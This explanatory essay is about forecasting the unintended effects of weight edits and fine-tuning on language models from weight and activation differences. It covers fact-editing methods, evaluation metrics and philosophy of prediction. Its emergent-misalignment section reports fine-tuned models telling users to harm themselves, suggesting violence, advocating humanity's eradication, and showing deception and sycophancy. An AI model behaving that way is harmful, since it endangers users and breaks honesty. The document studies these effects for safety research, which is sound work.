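# Predicting the unintended effects of a weight edit from its activation signature

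## Weight edits, activation changes and two kinds of unintended effect

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. Developers often change the weights later to correct an outdated fact or teach a new skill. Any such deliberate change is a weight edit, whether it touches a single fact or comes from extensive further training. The change in behaviour that the developers wanted is the on-target effect, and any other change, welcome or not, is an off-target effect. For example, correcting one fact can disrupt a model's answers about other facts, and training on faulty code can make a polite assistant hostile in ordinary conversation.

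Developers mostly discover off-target effects by testing the edited model, which works only for the behaviours they thought to test. Some researchers have therefore tried to predict these effects from the edit itself and the changes it causes inside the model.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors, and all the other numbers the model computes on the way to its output, are its activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

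Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the token vectors through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If *h* is the vector at one token position, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP, then at layer *l*

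h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

This running sum is called the residual stream. A change to an early layer's output stays in the sum and becomes part of the input to every later layer.

An MLP contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the pair as a memory. The first matrix and the nonlinear function turn the incoming vector into a key, and the second matrix turns the key into a value, which is added to the residual stream. When the input mentions the Space Needle, the key represents the Space Needle and the value encodes its properties, such as its location in Seattle.

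Their evidence comes from causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual statements, then ran it again with random noise on the tokens that name the subject. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the recovery peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Middle MLP layers clearly take part in recalling facts, but the experiment does not quite establish that the facts are stored there and nowhere else.

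A direction is a vector in the space of possible activations that researchers take to stand for some feature or trait, and a subspace is the span of a few such vectors. To measure how strongly an activation expresses the trait, researchers project the activation onto the direction. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, reports one such direction in a 32-billion-weight Qwen coding model, which both insecure code and harmful answers activate. Whether a direction's label is accurate depends on the examples used to find it. If the harmful and harmless texts also differ in tone or topic, a direction that separates them could represent one of those differences instead of harmfulness.

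### Editing a single fact

One family of weight edits, locate-then-edit methods, looks for the weights that matter most for a fact and changes them. The first well-known example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper. ROME alters one MLP matrix. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, it records the key that the model computes at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random passages placed before the name. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while largely preserving the model's general description of the subject. Finally, it changes the matrix so that the old key retrieves the new value, disturbing the matrix's other contents as little as possible. The change has rank one, so for any input it adds some multiple of a single fixed vector to the matrix's output.

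ROME edits one fact at a time and works poorly over long sequences of edits. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to thousands of facts at once. MEMIT, the extended method, spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights) and computes the best tradeoff between storing the new facts and keeping the old ones. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer in 96.7% of cases, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. Making the same 10,000 edits one after another with ROME cut that accuracy to 0.9%.

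*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the compromise with a constraint. It estimates the keys of existing knowledge from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, finds the input directions that those keys hardly use, and confines the edit to those directions. The edited matrix then returns almost exactly the same output as before for any of the sampled keys, but the sample doesn't cover everything the model has learned. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3 scored 67.9% on questions about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed. It scored 51.6% with MEMIT, so the constraint helps a great deal, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%.

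Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same result (69.0%) and then tested larger numbers of edits. Performance held through 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. They also found that large-scale editing weakened the model's refusals of unsafe requests, although fact edits are not meant to affect refusals.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

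Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the example responses more probable. Nobody chooses where the weights change or what any matrix should store, and the changes may spread across every layer.

Storing a full set of changed weights for each purpose is expensive, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the change:

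W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries. In one configuration, the file for a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA also makes the edit convenient to study, because the product BA is the whole edit and is already separate from W₀, which holds what the model learned earlier.

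### The signature of an edit

Fact edits and fine-tuning runs look very different from the outside, but the same two quantities describe both. The weight difference is the weights after the edit minus the weights before it:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses the same form for fact edits, with the new parameters equal to the old ones plus an update. In LoRA, ΔW is BA. The activation difference is the corresponding subtraction for activations, on one and the same input x:

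Δh(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

It can be measured in more than one way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses the residual stream after the last layer, on the user's prompt without the model's reply, and either averages it over all the prompt's tokens or takes only the last token. The average covers the whole prompt but can dilute the signal, while the last token is closest to the model's choice of its first word.

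A signature combines the weight difference with the activation differences it causes on a stated set of inputs. The description has to include the input set because the effect of ΔW depends on the vectors it multiplies. The same ΔW can barely change the activations on one prompt and change them greatly on another, so signatures of the same edit may look quite different for programming prompts and for casual conversation. Activation differences show the edit's effect only on inputs that somebody has run.

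### Emergent misalignment

The best-known off-target effect of fine-tuning comes from an experiment that Betley and colleagues first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with code that contained security vulnerabilities. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the prompts did not ask for insecure code. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Broad harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data is called emergent misalignment. Giordani reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open-weight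 model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. Secure code did not produce the effect, so programming data alone does not cause it. The more instructive control used the same insecure code, but the user's request explained that the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. This educational version did not cause broad misalignment, even though, as Giordani points out, the assistant's replies are identical in the two datasets. A forecast based only on the replies would therefore have been the same for both models, and wrong about one of them.

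The difference already appears in the gradients, the directions in which single examples would push the weights. Giordani compared gradients for the two kinds of data and found that those from the same dataset often resembled each other, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Some of the opposition may be an artefact, because he subtracted the common mean before comparing them, which tends to place two clusters on opposite sides of zero. The separation is still notable, given that the datasets have the same replies.

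To count misaligned answers, Betley and colleagues had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. Domingues and colleagues keep the original thresholds. They count an answer as coherent if its coherence score is above 50, and a coherent answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. Fine-tuning can damage a model's general competence, so the coherence threshold keeps garbled answers from being counted as misaligned.

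A misalignment rate is meaningful only alongside the questions used to measure it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, finance and sports data, based on eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside the training domain. Other prompts could easily have given different rates. Zhang and colleagues found that the 24 questions they reused from the original study almost always drew the most misaligned answers, and that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 between questions. The rate also depends on the judge and thresholds chosen.

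Domingues and colleagues also object to the single rate because it hides which behaviours a model shows, and this objection matters most for prediction. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then scored each result separately on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. The test has 3,202 items, and they left out any from the domain of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate had quite different profiles, so one can predict the rate correctly and still be wrong about what the model will do.

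### Ripple effects

Fact edits also have off-target effects, some of which are desirable. An edit that moves a footballer to a club abroad should also change his league and country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that checks whether an edit changes the other answers it should and leaves the rest unchanged. One example edit gives the musician Prince a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and six kinds of question follow from it.

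| Kind of question | Example after the edit | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Changes to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes to include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes to include Carminowe |
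| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Stays Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues generated such questions from Wikidata, a public database, for recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects. They scored only successful edits, and only questions whose original answers the model knew before the edit. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. Models nearly always applied the new fact to an alias. They did much worse on its logical consequences, especially for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

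On GPT-2 XL, three editing methods scored between 34% and 39% on relation specificity, which tests whether an edit preserves facts about the subject that it should not change. The model had answered these questions correctly before the edit, so an edit without side effects would have scored close to 100%. Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 XL. In 27% of them, the model still gave its original answer, which the edit had failed to update. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer.

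They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. LLaMA could evidently infer many of the consequences from information already stored in its weights, but the weight edit did not trigger those inferences.

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give examples of these failures. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should name Arabic as his language, but it tends to answer "Syria". It also completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", as though the word "not" were absent.

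Cohen and colleagues use the term ripple effect only for the changes that should follow from an edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use it for the unintended changes that an edit actually causes in answers about other facts. Prediction is concerned with these actual changes, including those that don't follow logically from the edit. Baser and colleagues divide them into two groups. Some affect the same entity, as when an edit to a person's birthplace changes the model's answer about his occupation. Others occur in what they call hidden space and affect facts with no apparent link to the edit, as when an update about politics alters an answer about music.

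RippleEdits does not cover the second group, because its questions stay within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an edit to the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but that the benchmark does not test this. There are too many distant facts to test them all, and knowledge of the world gives little help in choosing which to test. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between the model's internal representations, which need not follow the connections that people see between facts. If this is right, the choice of which facts to test has to be based on the model itself.

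Emergent misalignment poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Security holes in code and advice to somebody who is bored have no subject matter in common, so a tester who checked only the model's code would have missed the effect. The aim is to predict, from the edit and its signature, which other behaviours will change, in which direction and by how much. For a fact edit, this means predicting the shift in the probability of each other answer, and for a fine-tuning run, the change in how often each kind of behaviour occurs.

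## What counts as a prediction, and what a correct one would show

A claim about an edit's off-target effects is a prediction only if it is made before anyone has tested the behaviour in question, whether or not the edit exists yet. After the tests, whoever makes the claim already knows the result, so the claim is an explanation, though it may be a good one.

Before an edit is made, a forecaster has only the original model and the planned edit. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets this task for fine-tuning. The forecaster receives a model, a training dataset and a type of failure such as deception, and gives the probability that training will make the failure more common. A warning is most useful at this point, because the developer can still change the data. But there is no weight difference yet, so there is no signature to forecast from.

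Most studies of prediction are retrospective. Chen and colleagues, for example, had to fine-tune the models and measure the results before they could score any forecast. When a forecast was made matters less than whether the results were used to make it. Philosophers call evidence "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). To keep their evidence use-novel, Chen and colleagues reserved the five most capable of their 17 models for the final test, along with datasets that the forecaster had not learned from.

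A forecast can't be made until all the information it uses is available. Zhang and colleagues recorded models' activations on evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used them to account for 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. But they fitted the formula linking activations to scores using scores that fine-tuned models had already received on other questions. Anyone using this method on a new edit would have to test some of the edited model's behaviour before predicting the rest, or show that a formula from an earlier edit still works.

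### When the signature already contains the answer

Activation differences can leak the answer more directly. A language model computes the probabilities for its next word from the last layer's vector at the last token. If the prompt is a test question, the activation difference at that point is very nearly the change in the probabilities for the first word of the answer, so using it to forecast the answer amounts to reading the answer. Activations at earlier layers reveal the answer less directly, but measuring them still requires running the edited model on the test question.

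Zhang and colleagues' work includes an example of each kind of measurement. They rebuilt the activation difference on each evaluation prompt from the main directions of change on the training prompts. With 128 directions, the rebuilt and actual differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 at the last token, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. The edit evidently moves activations on both sets of prompts in related directions. But the rebuilding starts from the evaluation difference itself, so using it as a forecast would be circular. Zhang and colleagues present it as a measure of overlap, which is fair.

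They also averaged the activation differences over the training prompts, added this average to the original model's activations on the evaluation prompts, and compared the result with the fine-tuned model's actual activations. This is a clean forecast because it uses no data from the fine-tuned model on the evaluation prompts. Adding the average brought the activations closer to the fine-tuned model's at layer 32, but not always at layer 64, the last layer. The method forecasts only activations, so predicting behaviour would take a further step.

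Neutral prompts are clean for the same reason, provided they really are neutral. "I am bored" is not, although it looks harmless, because researchers use prompts like it to test for emergent misalignment.

Even clean measurements can make a prediction circular if someone chooses among them after seeing the effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied whether the similarity between two steering directions predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. One similarity measure worked best on two Gemma models and another on a Qwen model, so picking the right one required the table of effects it was supposed to predict. The same problem arises when choosing the layer, token or direction for a signature. Making these choices on one set of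 edits and scoring the forecasts on another avoids the problem.

### What a forecast has to specify

A testable forecast specifies a behaviour and the direction and size of its expected change. It also specifies the test questions and the judge, because a misalignment rate depends on both. "This edit may make the model less safe" is too vague to test, since almost any result would be consistent with it.

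Size requires a scale. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, have a judge model score 24 traits from 0 to 100, and then stretch the ends of the scale. For a judge's score *s*, they compute

logit((s + 0.5)/101), where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q))

They average this over the test prompts and divide it by the typical spread for that trait. The effect of an edit is the value after it minus the value before. Before the division, a rise from 1 to 3 counts as 0.87 on this scale, and a rise from 50 to 52 counts as only 0.08. This suits safety work, where the first appearance of a rare behaviour matters a great deal, but it also magnifies the judge's small errors near the ends of its scoring range.

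There are several ways to score the forecasts, and each can flatter a bad one.

Hunter and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the predicted and measured effects but not their absolute sizes. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3, a forecast of −3, −2 and −1 gets a perfect correlation even though every sign is wrong. Its sign accuracy, the share of effects forecast in the right direction, would be 0%. But sign accuracy gives negligible and huge effects equal weight, and if 70% of the effects are increases, a forecaster who always answers "increase" scores 70%.

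Error on held-out edits, meaning edits that played no part in building the forecast, tests size as well. One common version is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where *y* is a measured effect, *ŷ* its forecast and *ȳ* the average measured effect. A forecaster who gives the average every time scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Chen and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. They also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. About 22% of their test cases were "yes", so always answering "no" would be right 78% of the time. Answering "50%" every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, but answering "22%" every time gives about 0.17. Their best forecaster's 0.134 is still an improvement,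 though a much smaller one than the comparison with 0.25 suggests. (Admittedly, nobody would know the 22% exactly in advance.)

The forecaster should also be tested on edits it has never seen, not just on unseen effects of familiar edits. If 24 edits each have 23 off-target effects, the table has 552 entries but only 24 independent attempts at changing a model. A forecaster that has seen 20 of an edit's effects may guess the other three from their pattern, without using the signature.

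Predictions can't score perfectly because the measurements are noisy. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt their table of effects from two separate sets of prompts, the rank correlation between the versions was between 0.73 and 0.86. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so their forecasters also had to predict chance differences between training runs.

### The baselines

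A good score means little unless simpler forecasts score worse, because a forecaster could learn some of what the signature contains without looking inside the model.

| Baseline | What it forecasts | What a tie with the signature would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Stronger edits change other behaviours more | The signature measures strength |
| General sensitivity of the target | Behaviours that move under most edits will move again | The signature adds nothing about this edit |
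| Drift | The model will change as it does under unrelated training | The signature registers that training took place |
| Text similarity | Prompts that resemble the edit's text will be affected most | Reading the data would have been enough |
| Results from another model | The same edit will have the same effects here | This model's internals add nothing useful |

The size of the edit can mean the length of ΔW as a vector or the strength of the on-target effect. Hunter and colleagues found that off-target effects grow as the on-target effect gets stronger.

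Sensitivity is easy to confuse with drift. A sensitive behaviour changes readily, perhaps increasing after one edit and decreasing after the next. Drift moves a behaviour in the same direction whatever the training was for. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example of sensitivity, in which traits that a model already expressed often fluctuated more during training that was not meant to teach any trait. To forecast drift, Hunter and colleagues average the effects on a behaviour across all the other edits to the same model. Chen and colleagues instead count a failure as having emerged only if it increased by more than benign training would explain, so forecasting drift earns no credit.

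To measure text similarity, the forecaster turns each text into a vector with an embedding model and compares the vectors. This method could be hard to beat on fact edits, where related facts often share names. It would do badly on emergent misalignment, where the affected topics are far from the training data, so beating it there would show little about a signature's predictive value.

Results from another model are harder to get, because someone has to make the same edit to that model too. Chen and colleagues use a majority vote among 12 other models fine-tuned on the same data. When available, such results are a demanding comparison because they already include the training data's actual effects.

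The signature should improve the forecast even when added to all the available baselines combined. Beating each baseline separately is not enough, because the signature might simply mix edit size with target sensitivity and so predict better than either one alone.

### Why prediction might count for more

Philosophers call building a theory to fit known results accommodation. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Whewell argued in the nineteenth century that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later attributed the extra support to the independent reasons people usually have for a hypothesis they propose in advance, rather than to the timing.

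*State of the field*, a survey by Douglas and Magnus, shows that the dispute is still open. But many philosophers accept weak predictivism, the view that successful prediction matters because it is a sign of some other virtue in a theory or in how its author arrived at it.

For weight edits, the most relevant virtue is the one in Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Real data contain noise, so a theory that fits them too closely has fitted some of the noise and will do worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober start from a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit to old data:

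log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, so each extra parameter must improve the fit enough to justify adding it. A signature can contain millions of numbers, while a study may have a few dozen edits. A linear formula with as many free coefficients as edits can generally fit every measured effect exactly, including the noise, and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new edit.

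Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. If two people reach the same theory, or theories whose Akaike scores can be compared directly, it makes no difference which of them had seen the data. This is a reasonable defence of careful retrospective work on weight edits. But comparing Akaike scores requires a full count of *k*, the number of adjustable parameters, including the layers, directions and prompt sets that a researcher tried and dropped. If a paper omits these, the reader cannot work out *k*, and success on new edits is then much better evidence than a close fit to old ones.

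Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, emphasizes severe tests, which a hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. She points out that a hypothesis can pass such a test even when it was built from the data. For example, the average exam score a teacher calculates for a class fits the scores by construction, and it is also bound to be true.

A researcher who searches through many hypotheses may find one that fits only by chance. Mayo's example is a study that compared a large number of childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely even if nothing real lay behind them. Activation signatures allow an even wider search. A researcher who tries 100 directions in each of 64 layers has 6,400 candidates, and if none were really connected to the off-target effect, about 320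 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level.

Severity is also why the baselines matter. Suppose someone uses an edit's signature to predict, correctly, that the edited model will become less cautious, but the model becomes less cautious after almost any fine-tuning. The prediction would have come true even if the proposed mechanism were wrong, so it was not a severe test of that mechanism.

Dellsén (2025), however, argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodation has a merit that prediction lacks. As the Stanford entry summarizes his reasoning, data that came before the hypothesis are less likely to have been manipulated in its favour. The risk of manipulation applies here because the person who forecasts a behaviour may also write the test questions and choose the judge. Fixing the questions, judge and thresholds before making the forecast removes most of this risk.

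### From a correct forecast to a mechanism

Suppose that a signature-based forecast beats the baselines on new edits. The argument that it has captured the mechanism needs these premises:

1. A mechanistic account says how the edit changes the model's computation, including on inputs that nobody has examined.
2. The account therefore implies what the off-target effects will be.
3. A mere correlate of those effects would be unlikely to get them right across many new edits.

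The claim about unexamined inputs is mostly right. Meng and colleagues' account of ROME, for instance, covers any prompt that produces the edited subject's key. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, regards explanation in general as a tool for generating new predictions. But a researcher who finds the layer responsible for a change on 150 medical prompts has explained the change only on those prompts. That the explanation also holds for other prompts is a further hypothesis. ΔW trivially covers every input, because together with the original weights it determines the probability of every answer the edited model could give. But finding those probabilities requires running the model, which is just testing it. A useful account has to be much shorter than the model, so it leaves things out.

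Those omissions make it hard to get from a mechanism to a forecast. Because an edit's effect varies with the input, nobody can forecast how often a behaviour will occur without knowing roughly what users will ask. Small errors can also grow. If an error in an estimated activation grows by 10% at each layer, it will be about 21 times as large after 32 layers. A slight error in the probabilities for the first word can then lead to a different word and a different answer. A correct account of the mechanism could therefore produce poor forecasts, just as good physics does for next month's weather. A failed forecast counts against the account only if the inputs were known and the expected error was small.

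The premise about correlates is the weakest, although it has some support. Similarity between steering directions is a plausible correlate of side effects, and Ong and colleagues found that it fails systematically. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it must be wrong about one of the two effects in every such pair.

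Other correlates do much better because they share a cause with the effects. A barometer reliably forecasts new storms but doesn't cause them. In fine-tuning, the training data affect both the signature and the behaviour. A signature could reflect a hostile tone in the data and correctly forecast hostile answers, even if the activation change it describes contributed nothing to them. Chen and colleagues' forecaster predicts failures without using any weights or activations. It combines a language model's assessment of the dataset with how often the failure usually occurs and how prone the original model is to it. On new models and new data, it reached an AUROC of 0.80, where chance is 0.50.

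The history of science contains similar successes. The Stanford entry cites critics of scientific realism who point out that Ptolemaic astronomy made impressive new predictions, and that John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier predicted Neptune's position using assumptions that later proved false.

So a correct forecast is evidence for the mechanism, and how strong it is depends on how often a correlate would have done as well. In terms of odds,

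odds after the forecast = odds before × Pr(success | mechanism) / Pr(success | correlate)

If the right mechanism would predict correctly 80% of the time, a success doubles the odds favoring it over a correlate that would succeed 40% of the time, and multiplies them by 16 if the correlate would succeed only 5% of the time. The best edits for the test are therefore those for which the mechanism and its rivals predict different effects. Training on insecure code and training on its educational version are a good pair, because the replies in the two datasets are identical and a signature that separates them must reflect something else. That might still be the wording of the users' requests, so the next pair should rule that out.

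Correct forecasts, however many, cannot fully replace an intervention as evidence of causation. In the philosopher James Woodward's account, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change that can affect Y only through X. For example, pushing down a barometer's needle does not bring rain, even though a falling needle predicts it. The equivalent test for a weight edit is to remove or alter the part of the signature thought to matter, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the off-target effect changes too.

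### Standards for explaining a behavioural change

*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo et al., 2026) proposes ten criteria for explaining why a model behaves differently after an intervention such as fine-tuning. The paper argues that explaining only the new model is inadequate because it cannot separate what the intervention changed from what was already there.

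| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | The same prompts and measures for both versions of the model |
| Localization | The change traced to particular layers or components |
| Contrastive relevance | A focus on internal differences that accompany the behavioural change |
| Robustness | The same explanation under paraphrased prompts and repeated training |
| Specificity | A control edit that separates the intervention's effects from drift |
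| Causal verifiability | Hypotheses that an intervention could show to be false |
| Operability | A practical way to reverse the change with little other damage |
| Onset localization | The point in training at which the explanation begins to apply |
| Traceability | A link from each claim to the data, prompts and settings behind it |
| Clarity | Intelligible claims that separate correlation from causal evidence |

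None of the ten criteria requires predicting untested behaviour. An explanation starts from a change already measured and found to exceed a threshold, so it could meet all ten without having predicted anything. Ciaperoni and colleagues write that explanations enable prediction, but only in reply to the objection that testing behaviour is enough, and their experiments explain changes they had already observed.

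Causal verifiability comes closest to prediction, because a falsifiable hypothesis requires stating in advance what an intervention will do. In the main example, fine-tuning on bad medical advice made a small Qwen model recommend urgent care less often. The largest internal change was in the third-to-last layer, and restoring that layer's original activations raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points. This tests the explanation, but only for the behaviour it was meant to explain. Onset localization could also help with forecasting, by giving early warning of a behaviour, if the internal change appeared earlier in training than the behaviour did.

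Another of their experiments shows that specificity matters for both forecasts and explanations. They gave the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1 descriptions of urgent medical situations, with and without the added words "but it's probably something serious". The addition made the original model recommend urgent care more often, but had almost no effect on a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A control version, fine-tuned on unrelated creative writing, also showed no significant response. The two fine-tuned versions differed by 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 7.5. The interval is wide enough to allow for a moderate effect of the medical data, but the experiment gives no reason to believe that the bad advice taught the model to disregard signs of danger.

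## Calculating an edit's effects from weights and activations

For ROME, the single-fact method described earlier, we can calculate exactly how the edited matrix will respond to other inputs. The calculation needs only the weight difference and the original model's activations, so it can't leak the effects being predicted, as the edited model's activations can. But it gives only that matrix's output, and the model's answer depends on many later steps. Fine-tuning has no such exact formula, but there is an approximation that works well for one small training step and tends to get worse as training continues.

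### The off-target term in a ROME edit

Let W be the MLP matrix that ROME edits, k* the key for the fact's subject, and v* the new value. The edit should change W's output for k* from Wk* to v*.

To keep the squared error on existing keys as small as possible, Meng and colleagues use a matrix C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. C records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys, and they estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia. If V holds the existing values and W already fits them as well as possible, then

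WC = VKᵀ

Requiring the new matrix to return v* for k* adds one term, in which Λ is a vector still to be found:

(W + ΔW)C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves ΔW C = Λk*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The requirement that ΔW k* = v* − Wk* then determines Λ, and the whole edit is

ΔW = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The effect on any other key k follows by multiplication:

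ΔW k = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the change the edit makes to the output for its own key, k*. The fraction is a single number, the overlap of k with k*. If the overlap is 1, the output for k changes by as much as the output for k*. If the overlap is 0.5, the output for k changes by half as much, and if it is 0, the output stays the same. A negative overlap moves the output in the opposite direction.

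The derivation assumes that W is the best possible fit to the model's keys and values. This is probably not true of a trained model, so ROME's edit may not be the least disruptive one available. The formula for ΔW k still holds, because it depends only on the ΔW that ROME applies.

The edit doesn't change the keys, since the model computes them before it reaches the edited matrix. A forecaster can therefore take k from the original model. MEMIT edits several layers, so this is true only of the earliest edited layer. Earlier edits change the keys in every later one.

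To see why C matters, suppose that keys have two entries and that C = diag(4, 1), so the first entry is typically twice as large as the second. Let k* = (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1), and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.

| Key k | Cosine similarity to k* | k*ᵀC⁻¹k | Share of the edit it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 0.6 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 |

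The edit changes (0, 1) by half and does not change (2, −1), even though (2, −1) is closer to k* by cosine similarity. (2, −1) resembles k* only in having a large first entry, which most keys have. ROME gives that entry little weight because so much existing knowledge depends on it. A tester who used cosine similarity to choose which facts to check would check (2, −1) before (0, 1).

The overlap also depends on which of the two facts the edit targets, because the denominator contains only the edited key. Editing (2, 1) changes the output for (0, 1) by half, whereas editing (0, 1) would change the output for (2, 1) by the full amount, since 1/1 = 1. As with steering, cosine similarity cannot capture this asymmetry.

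### Overlap between real facts

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive the same term in *Knowledge in Superposition* and measure it in eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. For 128 facts that all the models knew, they recorded the key at the last token of each subject and calculated the overlap between every pair of keys. They attribute nonzero overlap to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to place them in directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular.

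Most overlaps were close to zero, with a few large exceptions, and larger models generally had smaller overlaps. Hu, Cao and colleagues also measured angles between keys in the last layer of two 8-billion-weight Llama models. After they rescaled the keys with C so that every direction was equally common, most angles were near 90 degrees. The angles between the original keys did not cluster this way. The difference in the toy example therefore also appears in real models, and plain similarity could easily be high for two facts even when editing one would not interfere with the other.

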